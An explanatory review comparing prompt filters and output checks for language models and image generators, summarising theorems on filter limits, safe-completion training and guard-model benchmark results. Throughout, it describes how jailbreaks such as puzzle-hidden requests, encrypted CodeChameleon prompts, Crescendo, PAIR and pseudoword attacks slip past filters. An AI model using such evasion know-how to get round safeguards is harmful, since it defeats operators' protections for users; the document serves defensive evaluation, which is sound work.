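Harm can also come from combining outputs. Glukhov and colleagues describe users who request the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and then assemble them. Each part has an ordinary use, so no single prompt or response reveals the plan. The researchers recommend borrowing measures from computer security, such as monitoring users and controlling access. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes attackers who want the model to produce a particular forbidden text from attackers who only need to infer the forbidden information from its responses. A check applied to each response separately may stop the first kind of attacker but not the second.

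### What the impossibility theorems prove

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter outside a model can't always be both efficient and reliable, under common assumptions in cryptography. The proof requires the filter to accept ordinary prompts, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

The main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take as much computing time to open as the maker chooses. One kind uses repeated squaring. If we start from 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, the first five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can use a shortcut to find the last number, but anyone else is believed to need every squaring. With very large numbers, the maker can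 set a puzzle that takes millions of squarings to open.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter doesn't. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, Ball and colleagues construct an attacker and a model for which no such filter can reliably tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The constructed model almost always behaves like an ordinary one on innocent prompts.

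The other theorems use different assumptions. Some cover any filter that runs in polynomial time (the field's usual definition of efficient computation), even one slower than the model.

| What the filter reads | Filters covered | What the construction adds | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much faster than the model | A model that opens hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles exist |
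| Prompt | Any polynomial-time filter | A secret key shared by attacker and model | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Prompt | Any polynomial-time filter | A model with a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
| Prompt and response | Any polynomial-time filter | A specially built model and measure of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The theorem about output filters relies on an unusual definition of harm. Ball and colleagues construct a model that hides puzzles in its responses, and they define harm so that it depends on what the puzzles contain. The filter can't solve the puzzles, so it can't separate these responses from harmless ones. They add that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as their example of a complex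 business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

The theorem about fast prompt filters does not rule out effective output checks. Once the constructed model has solved the puzzle, it answers almost as it would have answered the undisguised request. If that answer is readable instructions, an output check can recognise them without solving the puzzle, because the model has already done that slow computation. To evade the check, the attacker would have to disguise the answer as well.

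These results prove that there are models no efficient filter can protect, but they don't show that everyday filters fail. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a "contrived" way. The theorems give no error rate for ordinary harmful prompts, and a filter could stop all of those and still be vulnerable to hidden puzzles. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further and reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. That would require every protected model to find and follow hidden instructions as the constructed one does.

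Ball and colleagues reply that artificial weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million through Ethereum, a system that runs contracts as computer programs, by using a flaw that had seemed contrived. The gap in computing power that their main theorem assumes is also realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that external filters must decide quickly and with little computation, while the model may reason at length. Whether the theorem describes a practical threat therefore depends mainly on whether real models will decode and follow requests that their filters can't read.

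*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, if a model can produce every possible text, even a filter with unlimited computing time can enforce a rule without error only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right verdict. A keyword list can perfectly enforce a ban on listed phrases, which is decidable. But a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action when run is undecidable, because a program might perform the action only after some other computation finishes, and no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary computation will finish.

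This theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate in practice either. Any real service limits the length of its outputs, and Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect filter then exists in principle, though it may be hard to find. They also show that, for any pattern of use, some filter blocks all forbidden outputs while wrongly blocking as small a share of traffic as desired. For programs, they suggest monitoring what the program does instead of judging its text. If the harmful actions can be listed, and a monitor can observe and stop each one, it can enforce the ban on them exactly.

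### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI made a similar shift in training, from judging the prompt to judging the output. It had previously trained models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how the earlier approach could fail. When asked in two ways for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material, the reasoning model o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

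The new method, called safe completions, rewards the model according to the response it produces. One grader scores safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is the product:

r = h × s.

A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is, because s = 0. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activities to depend on whether the response would make harm materially easier, rather than on whether the user was seeking instructions.

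Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activities.

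Human reviewers compared the same two models on prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%; the rest were ties.

The difference was larger between OpenAI's released models. GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completions, scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking is also a newer and more capable model, so these differences can't all be attributed to the training method.

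Some of the gain in helpfulness also comes from how it was scored. The automated grader gave a bare refusal the lowest score, 1 out of 4, and scored responses higher if they offered safety advice or alternatives. The safe-completion model gained more than a point on malicious prompts, where the refusal model would often have refused outright. The human preferences are better evidence than these scores that users would value the change.

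These experiments test how a model learns to write its own answers, not how well a separate output check would work. But they do show that judging responses can allow help that a yes-or-no decision about the prompt would rule out. The prompt still matters under OpenAI's policy. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model is supposed to refuse even general information that it could give to someone else. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method for steering a model while it runs, also keeps the line between requests to answer and requests to refuse, but changes what the refusals contain.

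## Does the same text classifier do better on responses than on prompts?

A guard model that can label both prompts and responses lets a tester run the same check before or after generation. Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with nine jailbreak methods, and ran three guard models in both positions. Two of them, Llama Guard and WildGuard, output a verdict directly, while GuardReasoner first writes out its reasoning.

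| Guard model | Attack success, guard before generation | Attack success, guard after generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% |

Moving each guard from before generation to after it, with the response available, changed the attack success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. Two of the three guards did slightly worse after generation.

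The versions run after generation did raise fewer false alarms. A nurse's question about dangerous doses of a painkiller may look like a request for help with self-harm, but the answer is likely to be a dose limit and a warning, which a guard can classify as harmless. An operator could choose a stricter threshold to catch more harmful content, while accepting some additional false alarms.

### Two ways to count what gets through

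Wang and colleagues also report a pass guardrail rate, the share of attacks that get past the guardrail. Output checks look better on this measure than on attack success, because the model's own refusals come after a prompt check but before an output check.

For example, if a prompt check misses 20 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 14 of those 20, the check has a pass rate of 20%, even though only 6 attacks produce harmful responses. An output check that also lets 6 harmful responses through has a pass rate of 6% if only harmful text counts as getting past it.

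A more compliant model would raise the output check's pass rate but not the prompt check's, because only the output check's pass rate depends on the model as well as the check.

### When there is nothing to flag

The counting method used by Xin and colleagues has the opposite effect. They started with 417 harmful requests, ran ten jailbreak methods against seven language models, and tested six filters. Five of the filters can check both prompts and responses, but the sixth, GradSafe, works only on prompts.

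The scores for prompts and responses were each calculated by dividing the number of items flagged by the number of harmful requests. This makes sense for prompts, which all seek something harmful. But many responses were refusals, so an output filter that correctly ignored a refusal scored the same as one that missed instructions for making a bomb.

Let s be the share of attacks that succeed, t the share of harmful responses that the filter flags, and f the share of other responses that it flags. The reported detection rate is then

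d = st + (1 − s)f.

If every attack succeeds, d equals t, the filter's true-positive rate. If none does, d equals f, and a perfect filter scores zero.

DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside several layers of fiction, had a 0% success rate against the open model Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 73% of the prompts, Llama Guard flagged 88%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged 99%. All three flagged 0% of the responses, which was correct if the responses were harmless.

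The formula also limits how much the refusals can explain. Since f can't be negative, t is at most d/s. Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's own answers, succeeded against GPT-4o 43% of the time. OpenAI's service flagged 76% of the prompts and 10% of the responses, so it caught at most 23% of the harmful responses (10/43), and fewer if any of the flagged responses were harmless. Llama Guard flagged 95% of the prompts and 11% of the responses, so it caught at most 26% of the harmful responses.

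In this case, the filters did do worse on responses than on prompts. The last answer in a gradual conversation may be hard to judge alone, and in Xin and colleagues' formula the output filter receives only the response. Llama Guard is designed to read a response together with its prompt, so this may not have been a fair test of it.

The judge did not count some of the flagged responses as successful attacks. For example, o3 flagged 77% of GPT-4o's responses to DeepInception, although only 5% of those attacks counted as successes. The judge, GPT-4, was prompted to give its top rating only to responses that fully carried out the harmful task. The other responses that o3 flagged may therefore include both partly harmful ones and false alarms.

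### Attacks that nearly always succeed

To avoid the problem with refusals, Xin and colleagues also plotted detection rates for only the successful attacks on the open model Mistral-7B. Four attacks succeeded against this model at least 94% of the time, so their detection rates across all attempts are close to the rates for harmful responses. The table gives the percentages of prompts and of responses that each of three filters flagged.

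| Attack | How it works | OpenAI service (prompts / responses) | Llama Guard (prompts / responses) | o3 (prompts / responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves the wording with a genetic algorithm | 49 / 47 | 67 / 81 | 23 / 86 |
| PAIR | A second language model revises the request after each failure | 73 / 78 | 87 / 76 | 73 / 98 |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but tries several branches and drops weak ones | 71 / 34 | 87 / 69 | 99 / 95 |
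| Adaptive | Adds a template and a suffix found by random search | 100 / 94 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 |

Averaged over the four attacks, OpenAI's service did 10 percentage points worse on responses than on prompts, and Llama Guard did 4 points worse. The o3 model did about 21 points better on responses, but most of that difference comes from AutoDAN. o3 flagged only 23% of the AutoDAN prompts aimed at Mistral, compared with at least 96% of those aimed at Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Vicuna. Without AutoDAN, o3 did about 7 points better on responses.

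Some classifiers that work on prompts are unsuitable for checking responses. Meta's PromptGuard flagged at least 99% of the prompts from these four attacks, but its flagging rate on the responses ranged from 3% to 78%. Meta trained it to recognise the language of attacks, which a model's response may not contain.

Running the same classifier on both prompts and responses also helps less than the separate rates suggest. For PAIR, OpenAI's service missed 27% of the prompts and 22% of the responses. If these misses had been independent, about 6% of the attacks would have got past both checks, but 18% did. The judge did not count 6% of the PAIR attacks as successful, so harmless responses can explain only part of the difference. The service probably misses some of the same content in both prompts and responses, such as subjects it was not trained to recognise.

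Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, also found that the PAIR attack succeeded more than half the time against each of two defences that checked both prompts and responses. One applied OpenAI's service to prompts and responses, and the other gave Llama Guard 3 each prompt and response together. Yeo and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of 15 parallel attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt earned the judge's highest score for harm. Xin and colleagues scored one prompt per request, which gives the attacker far fewer chances.

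OpenAI's classifier also made the system refuse many more harmless questions from XSTest, a test set of safe questions that sound dangerous and unsafe ones that resemble them. Yeo and colleagues added the prompt and output checks at the same time, so their result doesn't show which check caused the refusals. Xin and colleagues measured false positives on harmless prompts but not on the responses to them, so their study can't confirm the reduction in false positives that Wang and colleagues found.

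### Requests that the filter cannot read

Checking responses helped most when an attacker disguised the request but the model answered it plainly. The CodeChameleon attack encrypts a harmful request and presents it as a programming task, with a function that decrypts it. It succeeded against GPT-4o 71% of the time.

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10% | 59% |
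| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% |
| o3 | 97% | 95% |

The first two filters missed most of the disguised prompts, but the model decrypted the request, which made the harmful content much easier for them to detect in the response. When OpenAI's service checked both prompts and responses, 41% of the attacks passed, the same share that the output check missed on its own. The prompt check therefore caught almost nothing that the output check would have let through.

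The o3 model did slightly better on prompts than on responses, presumably because it could recognise the disguised request without seeing the response. An output check is most useful when the prompt filter is much weaker than the model it protects. Many filters are, because operators want them to be fast and cheap to run. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast prompt filters relies on a similar gap between filter and model.

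A few of Xin and colleagues' published figures can't be right. For the Adaptive attack on GPT-4o, they report that OpenAI's service flagged 76% of the prompts but 39% of the attacks passed both checks, when at most 24% could have. Several other figures for that attack match those for another attack, which suggests a copying error. These errors are a reason to disregard gaps of a few points, but not a gap of 49 points when a similar gap appears with GPT-4 Turbo, where the service flagged 1% of the CodeChameleon prompts and 53% of the responses.

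### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

An operator can apply the output check to only some responses. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a system that reviews a response only when the prompt check is inconclusive. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, answers a developer's question with a probability, which here was the probability that a text was harmful.

The test used 970 prompts: 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, and 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions from XSTest. The protected model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and each answer could have at most 120 tokens (words or pieces of words).

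In the simplest setup, Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. In the tiered setup, it blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. When a prompt scored in between and the model answered it, Jev reviewed the answer and blocked it if it scored 0.5 or more.

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Prompt check, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
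| Tiers without output review | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Tiers with output review | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Prompt check, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiers with output review, all thresholds retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% |

Adding output review as a second check reduced the share of harmful prompts answered by about 1 percentage point and raised refusals of safe prompts by 2.4 points. Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, of which 7 were responses to harmful prompts and 6 to safe ones. One of the researchers read all 13 and judged 7 of the answers harmful and 6 safe, so the review made almost as many wrong blocks as right ones.

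A prompt check with a better threshold did better than the original tiers at the same rate of wrong refusals. After retuning, the tiers led by only 0.7 points, measured on the same prompts used to choose the thresholds. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the two setups performed identically, because the best tiered system they found used no output review.

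The scoring may have put output review at a disadvantage. A harmful prompt counted as answered whenever a response reached the user without a recognised refusal, even if the response was harmless. In a sample of 40 such responses from the unfiltered model, 6 were safe. If an output check correctly released a safe response, the study counted that as a failure. For example, Jev gave the prompt "Where can I find people to shoot?" a score of 0.78 but gave the answer 0.01. The tiered system released the answer, and the study counted this as a failure regardless of what the answer contained.

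The researchers identified refusals using a keyword list of 14 phrases. This method misclassified a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

Jev also reviewed each answer without seeing the prompt. It scored a question about staging a massacre for a TV show at 0.41 but the answer at 0.64, so the review blocked an answer that the simple prompt check would have allowed. The question mentioned the TV show, and an exchange classifier could have taken that into account.

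The small model and short answers make it hard to generalise from these results, since a stronger model might give longer, more dangerous answers that are easier to recognise. The study also doesn't test output review alone. It measures what a second check adds in the 8% of cases where the first was unsure, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

### Benchmark scores for guard models

Developers of guard models usually report separate scores for prompts and responses. The standard measure is F1, which combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful items flagged, FP the number of harmless items flagged and FN the number of harmful items missed. Scores here are percentages, so a perfect guard scores 100.

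*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) collects scores for about 20 guards and weights all benchmarks equally. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates many of the same models but gives larger benchmarks more weight. The table shows four guards that appear in both papers.

| Guard model | Prompts, equal weights | Responses, equal weights | Prompts, weighted by size | Responses, weighted by size |
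|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.4 | 70.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 | 81.4 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 86.2 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 81.3 |

With equal weights, all four guards score lower on responses. In Liu and colleagues' results, WildGuard does equally well on prompts and responses, and Qwen3Guard does better on responses. But when Qwen3Guard is set to treat borderline content more loosely, it scores higher on prompts (83.7) than on responses (79.1). Whether it does better on prompts or responses therefore depends on how strictly the operator sets it to treat borderline content.

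These averages also come from different test sets for prompts and responses. Lenin and colleagues used seven benchmarks for prompts and six for responses, with only three in common. *GLiGuard* (2026) shares only one benchmark between the two tasks, and *ConsisGuard* (2026) shares two. A lower average on responses may simply mean that the response benchmarks were harder.

Results are mixed when the same classifier is scored on prompts and responses from the same benchmark. On WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial prompts, all eight guards with both scores did worse on responses. WildGuard, for example, scored 88.9 on prompts and 75.4 on responses. On Aegis 2.0, four of the eight did better on responses, three did worse and one scored the same.

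HaloGuard has separate guards for prompts and responses, each with 0.8 billion parameters and built from the same written policy. The prompt guard, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), scored 95.9 on WildGuardTest, while the response guard scored 71.9. The response guard flagged 4.9% of the harmless responses and missed 30.1% of the harmful ones.

Part of such a gap can come from F1, which depends on how common harmful items are. Suppose a guard flags 80% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones. If half the items are harmful, its F1 is 86.5. If 16.7% are harmful, as with the responses in WildGuardTest, its F1 falls to 78.1, even though it is just as accurate on each kind of item. Models refuse many harmful prompts, so harmful responses are often rarer than harmful prompts, which lowers F1 for output checks.

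Errors in the benchmarks add more uncertainty. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an early version of their guard and attributed 19.4% of them to wrong labels in the benchmark. Disagreements about policy were involved in 18.1%, with some overlap. Differences of one or two points between scores on prompts and responses therefore mean little.

### Output checks that judge the prompt

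A guard that runs after the model can still base its decision mostly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses, each containing a harmful and a harmless response to the same prompt, so the prompt could not be used to tell them apart. The first version of their guard, which read both prompt and response, flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless one, a mistake that a guard using the responses would be expected to make occasionally.

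The harmful responses turned harmful partway through, but the guard typically flagged them 40 tokens before that point. The cause was probably its training data, in which almost 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, leaving few examples of responses that turned harmful later.

An exchange classifier with this habit would stop mostly the same attacks before and after generation. This could partly explain why moving the guards changed attack success so little in Wang and colleagues' test. But those guards must have made some use of the responses, because they raised fewer false alarms after generation.

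Lenin and colleagues reduced the problem by training their guard model on another 106,043 responses, pairing each harmless response with a harmful response to the same prompt. They then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. The average F1 on six response benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains were on XSTest and WildGuardTest, where most responses are harmless answers to prompts that sound harmful.

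The harmful counterparts were essential. In an earlier attempt, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching harmful ones. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered the true-positive rate by 17 percentage points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

The developers excluded the test items from training, but they had used the guard's errors on these same benchmarks to decide what the new training data should cover, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar text. Averaging the weights also brought back some of the guard's earlier behavior. In an earlier round, the newly trained version caught 72.6% of the responses that turned harmful partway through, but the averaged version caught only 47.6%. The developers accepted this because averaging raised overall F1 from 76.3 to 81.0.

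### How much comes from position?

In Wang and colleagues' test, attack success depended much more on which classifier was used than on whether it ran before or after generation. Replacing Llama Guard with GuardReasoner lowered attack success by 9.2 percentage points before generation and 8.4 points after it, while moving any one guard between the two positions changed it by at most 1.5 points. The difference between a word list and a classifier can be even larger, as it was in Jin and colleagues' test of image prompts, but the classifiers that caught the most there also flagged many more harmless prompts.

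When an output classifier stops more harmful text than a prompt keyword filter, most of the difference therefore probably comes from using a classifier instead of keywords. A prompt classifier would provide much of the same protection. The main benefit of classifying the response instead is fewer wrong blocks, and even that depends on the classifier using what the response contains. In the Jev study, a reviewer that saw only the response added wrong blocks.

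Disguised requests are the main exception. With CodeChameleon, checking responses instead of prompts raised detection by 49 percentage points for OpenAI's service and 46 for Llama Guard, but lowered it by 2 for o3. An operator could also improve detection by continuing to check prompts but replacing OpenAI's service with o3, which raised detection from 10% to 97%. For this kind of attack, checking responses and using a better prompt classifier are partly substitutes.

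These figures can't be combined into one percentage for the effect of position and another for the effect of method. None of these studies moved a word list from prompts to responses, so they don't show how much that would help. It might help a lot against CodeChameleon, since an encrypted request contains none of the listed words but an unencrypted answer might contain some.

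## How do the two checks compare in image and video generators?

An image prompt is usually a sentence or two, and the generator fills in everything the prompt leaves out. "A party on a beach" doesn't specify how old the guests are, what they are wearing or what they are doing. An image checker examines those details in the finished picture, while a prompt check can only predict them from the text.

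In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often supposedly risky prompts produce risky pictures. The share was 32% for I2P, the widely used collection that Jin and colleagues relabelled, and between 46% and 55% for four other collections. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results mainly to ambiguous wording and the randomness of the generators, although averages like these could also come from mixing prompts that always produce harm with prompts that never do. A prompt check does worst on ambiguous prompts that produce harm only some of the time.

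The same prompt can also be much riskier in one generator than in another. Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt twice in each generator and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one risky picture. For requests for explicit pornography, the share was 97.6% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20.8% in PixArt-alpha, whose developers had probably trained it to avoid nudity. For company logos, it was 73.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 98.2% in the newer Stable Diffusion 3, which is better at drawing lettering. An operator who changes generators may therefore have to retune a prompt check, whereas an image checker examines the pictures themselves, whichever generator made them.

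The text of a prompt is even less informative when the user is editing an image. A request to change the clothes in an uploaded photo may be harmless if the photo shows a shop's mannequin, but abusive if it shows a classmate. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT Images 2.5 therefore analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together to look for malicious edits.

### How an image checker works

The early checker in Stable Diffusion relied on embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To compare a picture's embedding u with a stored concept's embedding v, the checker calculates their cosine similarity:

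cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a forbidden concept was at (0.8, 0.6). A picture at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a picture at (0, 1) would have a similarity of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the checker would block the first picture and allow the second. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and each concept can have its own threshold.

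Like a keyword list, this design can find only what someone has stored, even though its comparison responds to meaning. Stable Diffusion's stored concepts were sexual, so the checker had nothing to compare with a picture of a beheading.

Other checkers, such as Q16 and Multihead Detector, also start from CLIP embeddings but add a classifier trained on labelled pictures. The classifier learns the boundary between safe and unsafe pictures instead of measuring the distance to a phrase. It can detect violence or hate if the training pictures include them, but a developer who wants to add a category has to collect examples and retrain it.

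The newest image checkers, including OpenAI's, are vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The operator writes a policy, and the model judges whether a picture violates it. These models can also read text inside a picture, which matters more as generators get better at producing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, during testing, a bioweapons expert found a few of the generator's infographics accurate enough to potentially help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI responded with a biological-risk policy written for images, which its checker applies to both inputs and outputs.

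Zhang and colleagues built a vision-language checker with only 3 billion parameters that correctly classified 91.8% of risky pictures. For each picture, they gave the checker a description of the risky elements the prompt was meant to produce, such as a masked man looting a jewellery case. A checker in a public service doesn't get this description, so its task is much harder.

### Image checkers tested alone

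Jin and colleagues tested seven image checkers on pictures from ten generators. They ran 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts through each generator and had people label the results. The final set contained 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures.

| Image checker | Type | Harmful pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | Classifier on CLIP embeddings | 41.0% | 6.4% |
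| Multihead Detector | Classifier on CLIP embeddings | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | Classifier on CLIP embeddings | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| Azure Image Moderation | Commercial service | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | Commercial service | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Llava Guard | Vision-language model | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | Vision-language model | 86.4% | 2.9% |

Six of the seven output checks missed at least 45% of the harmful pictures, so running a check after generation does not ensure that it works well. Both commercial services also did worse on pictures than on prompts, where Azure caught 32.4% of the harmful items and OpenAI caught 43.8%.

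A lower threshold would not have made OpenAI's service better at separating harmful pictures from harmless ones. Given a random pair of one harmful and one harmless picture, it scored the harmful one higher only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. This may be because the service doesn't assess some categories of harm in images, or because the test setup was faulty.

GPT-4o was much better at judging pictures than prompts. When Jin and colleagues gave it a few worked examples, it flagged 86.7% of harmful prompts but also 28.7% of harmless ones. On pictures, it flagged almost the same share of harmful ones but only 2.9% of harmless ones. This fits the idea that suspicious prompts often produce harmless pictures. But the harmless pictures came from prompts chosen partly for their low harmfulness scores, so they may have been easier to judge than the harmless prompts.

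### Both checks under attack

Jin and colleagues also tested a complete system, in which GPT-4o-mini checked prompts and Multihead Detector checked images. They disguised 400 harmful prompts with five attack methods and ran them through seven generators. The table gives the range across the generators.

| Attack | Method | Passed both checks | Passed both and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Searches for substitute words by trial and error | 6.8–8.3% | 6.8–8.3% |
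| MMA | Optimises strings of pseudowords | 4.3–5.3% | 4.3–5.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Builds prompts from extracted concepts | 0.5–0.8% | 0.5–0.8% |
| PGJ | Has a language model reword the request | 49.8–52.3% | 1.8–6.0% |
| DACA | Has a language model reword the request | 54.0–58.5% | 4.8–8.3% |

The two attacks that used language models produced natural sentences, and about half of these got past both checks. But at most about one in seven of the resulting pictures was harmful. Either the new wording had lost the original meaning, or the image checker had removed many of the harmful pictures.

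The study reports only the combined result, so the contribution of each check can only be estimated. DACA succeeded with 8.25% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the image checker, Multihead Detector, caught 53.5% of the harmful pictures, as it did when tested alone, then about 17.7% of the prompts produced harmful pictures (8.25/0.465). The remaining prompts would have either been blocked by the prompt check or produced nothing harmful. This estimate could be well off, because pictures from disguised prompts may be harder or easier to recognise than those in the other test.

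### A keyword list that beat two image checkers

Zhang and colleagues found a case where a prompt keyword filter clearly did better than image checkers. They ran their 6,432 risky prompts, covering 14 categories, through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different filters. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still led to at least one risky picture, so lower is better.

| Filter | What it reads | Explicit pornography | Blood | Logos | Political figures | Average of 14 categories |
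|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 2.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| NSFW-T, a text classifier | Prompt | 1.3 | 26.1 | 62.7 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| NSFW-I, an image classifier | Picture | 17.2 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 66.2 |
| Q16, an image classifier | Picture | 83.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 51.0 |
| All four together | Both | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 8.9 |

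The average for NSFW-T is the mean of its 14 published category results. The paper prints 17.0%, which does not match them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in pictures, because text tends to name the risk while pictures show it in many ways. But their prompts were unusually explicit. They had GPT-4o rewrite every prompt to make the risky meaning clear, then discarded prompts that did not produce the intended content. They also wrote the keyword list for this benchmark, with entries for each category, because existing lists didn't cover its range of risks. Jin and colleagues tested a list that had not been written for their prompts, and it caught 15.6% of them.

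The study gives no false-positive rates either. A keyword list that stops most requests for political figures probably also stops many requests for ordinary editorial cartoons. The study also counted a prompt as a failure if either of its two pictures got through. This puts image checkers at a disadvantage, because they must judge each picture separately, while a prompt filter makes one decision that covers both. If a checker misses 30% of risky pictures and its errors are independent, at least one of two risky pictures gets through 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²).

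The two image classifiers also represented output checks poorly. NSFW-I worked reasonably well on pornography, which it was built to find, but did almost nothing in other categories. Q16 showed the opposite pattern. Neither was designed to recognise logos, and adding them barely changed the results for logos. A well-chosen keyword list can therefore beat a classifier trained for a different task, as it did in some of Jin and colleagues' prompt categories.

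The keyword list did much worse once Zhang and colleagues disguised the prompts. The MMA attack replaced risky words with pseudowords that the generator still responded to, and risky pictures got through in many categories. NSFW-T stopped most of these prompts but was vulnerable to attacks that used a language model to express the request through metaphors. The two image classifiers remained weak against all five attacks.

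### Both checks on the same pictures

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks and let the generator run. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined which ones violated OpenAI's policy. OpenAI then measured whether the prompt check and the image check would each have stopped the violating pictures. It tested both the standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before drawing.

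| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 685 | 464 |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Only the image check caught | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Both missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The image check caught 10 percentage points more than the prompt check in standard mode and 29 points more in thinking mode. Adding an image check to a prompt check would have stopped another 129 pictures in standard mode, while adding a prompt check to an image check would have stopped another 60.

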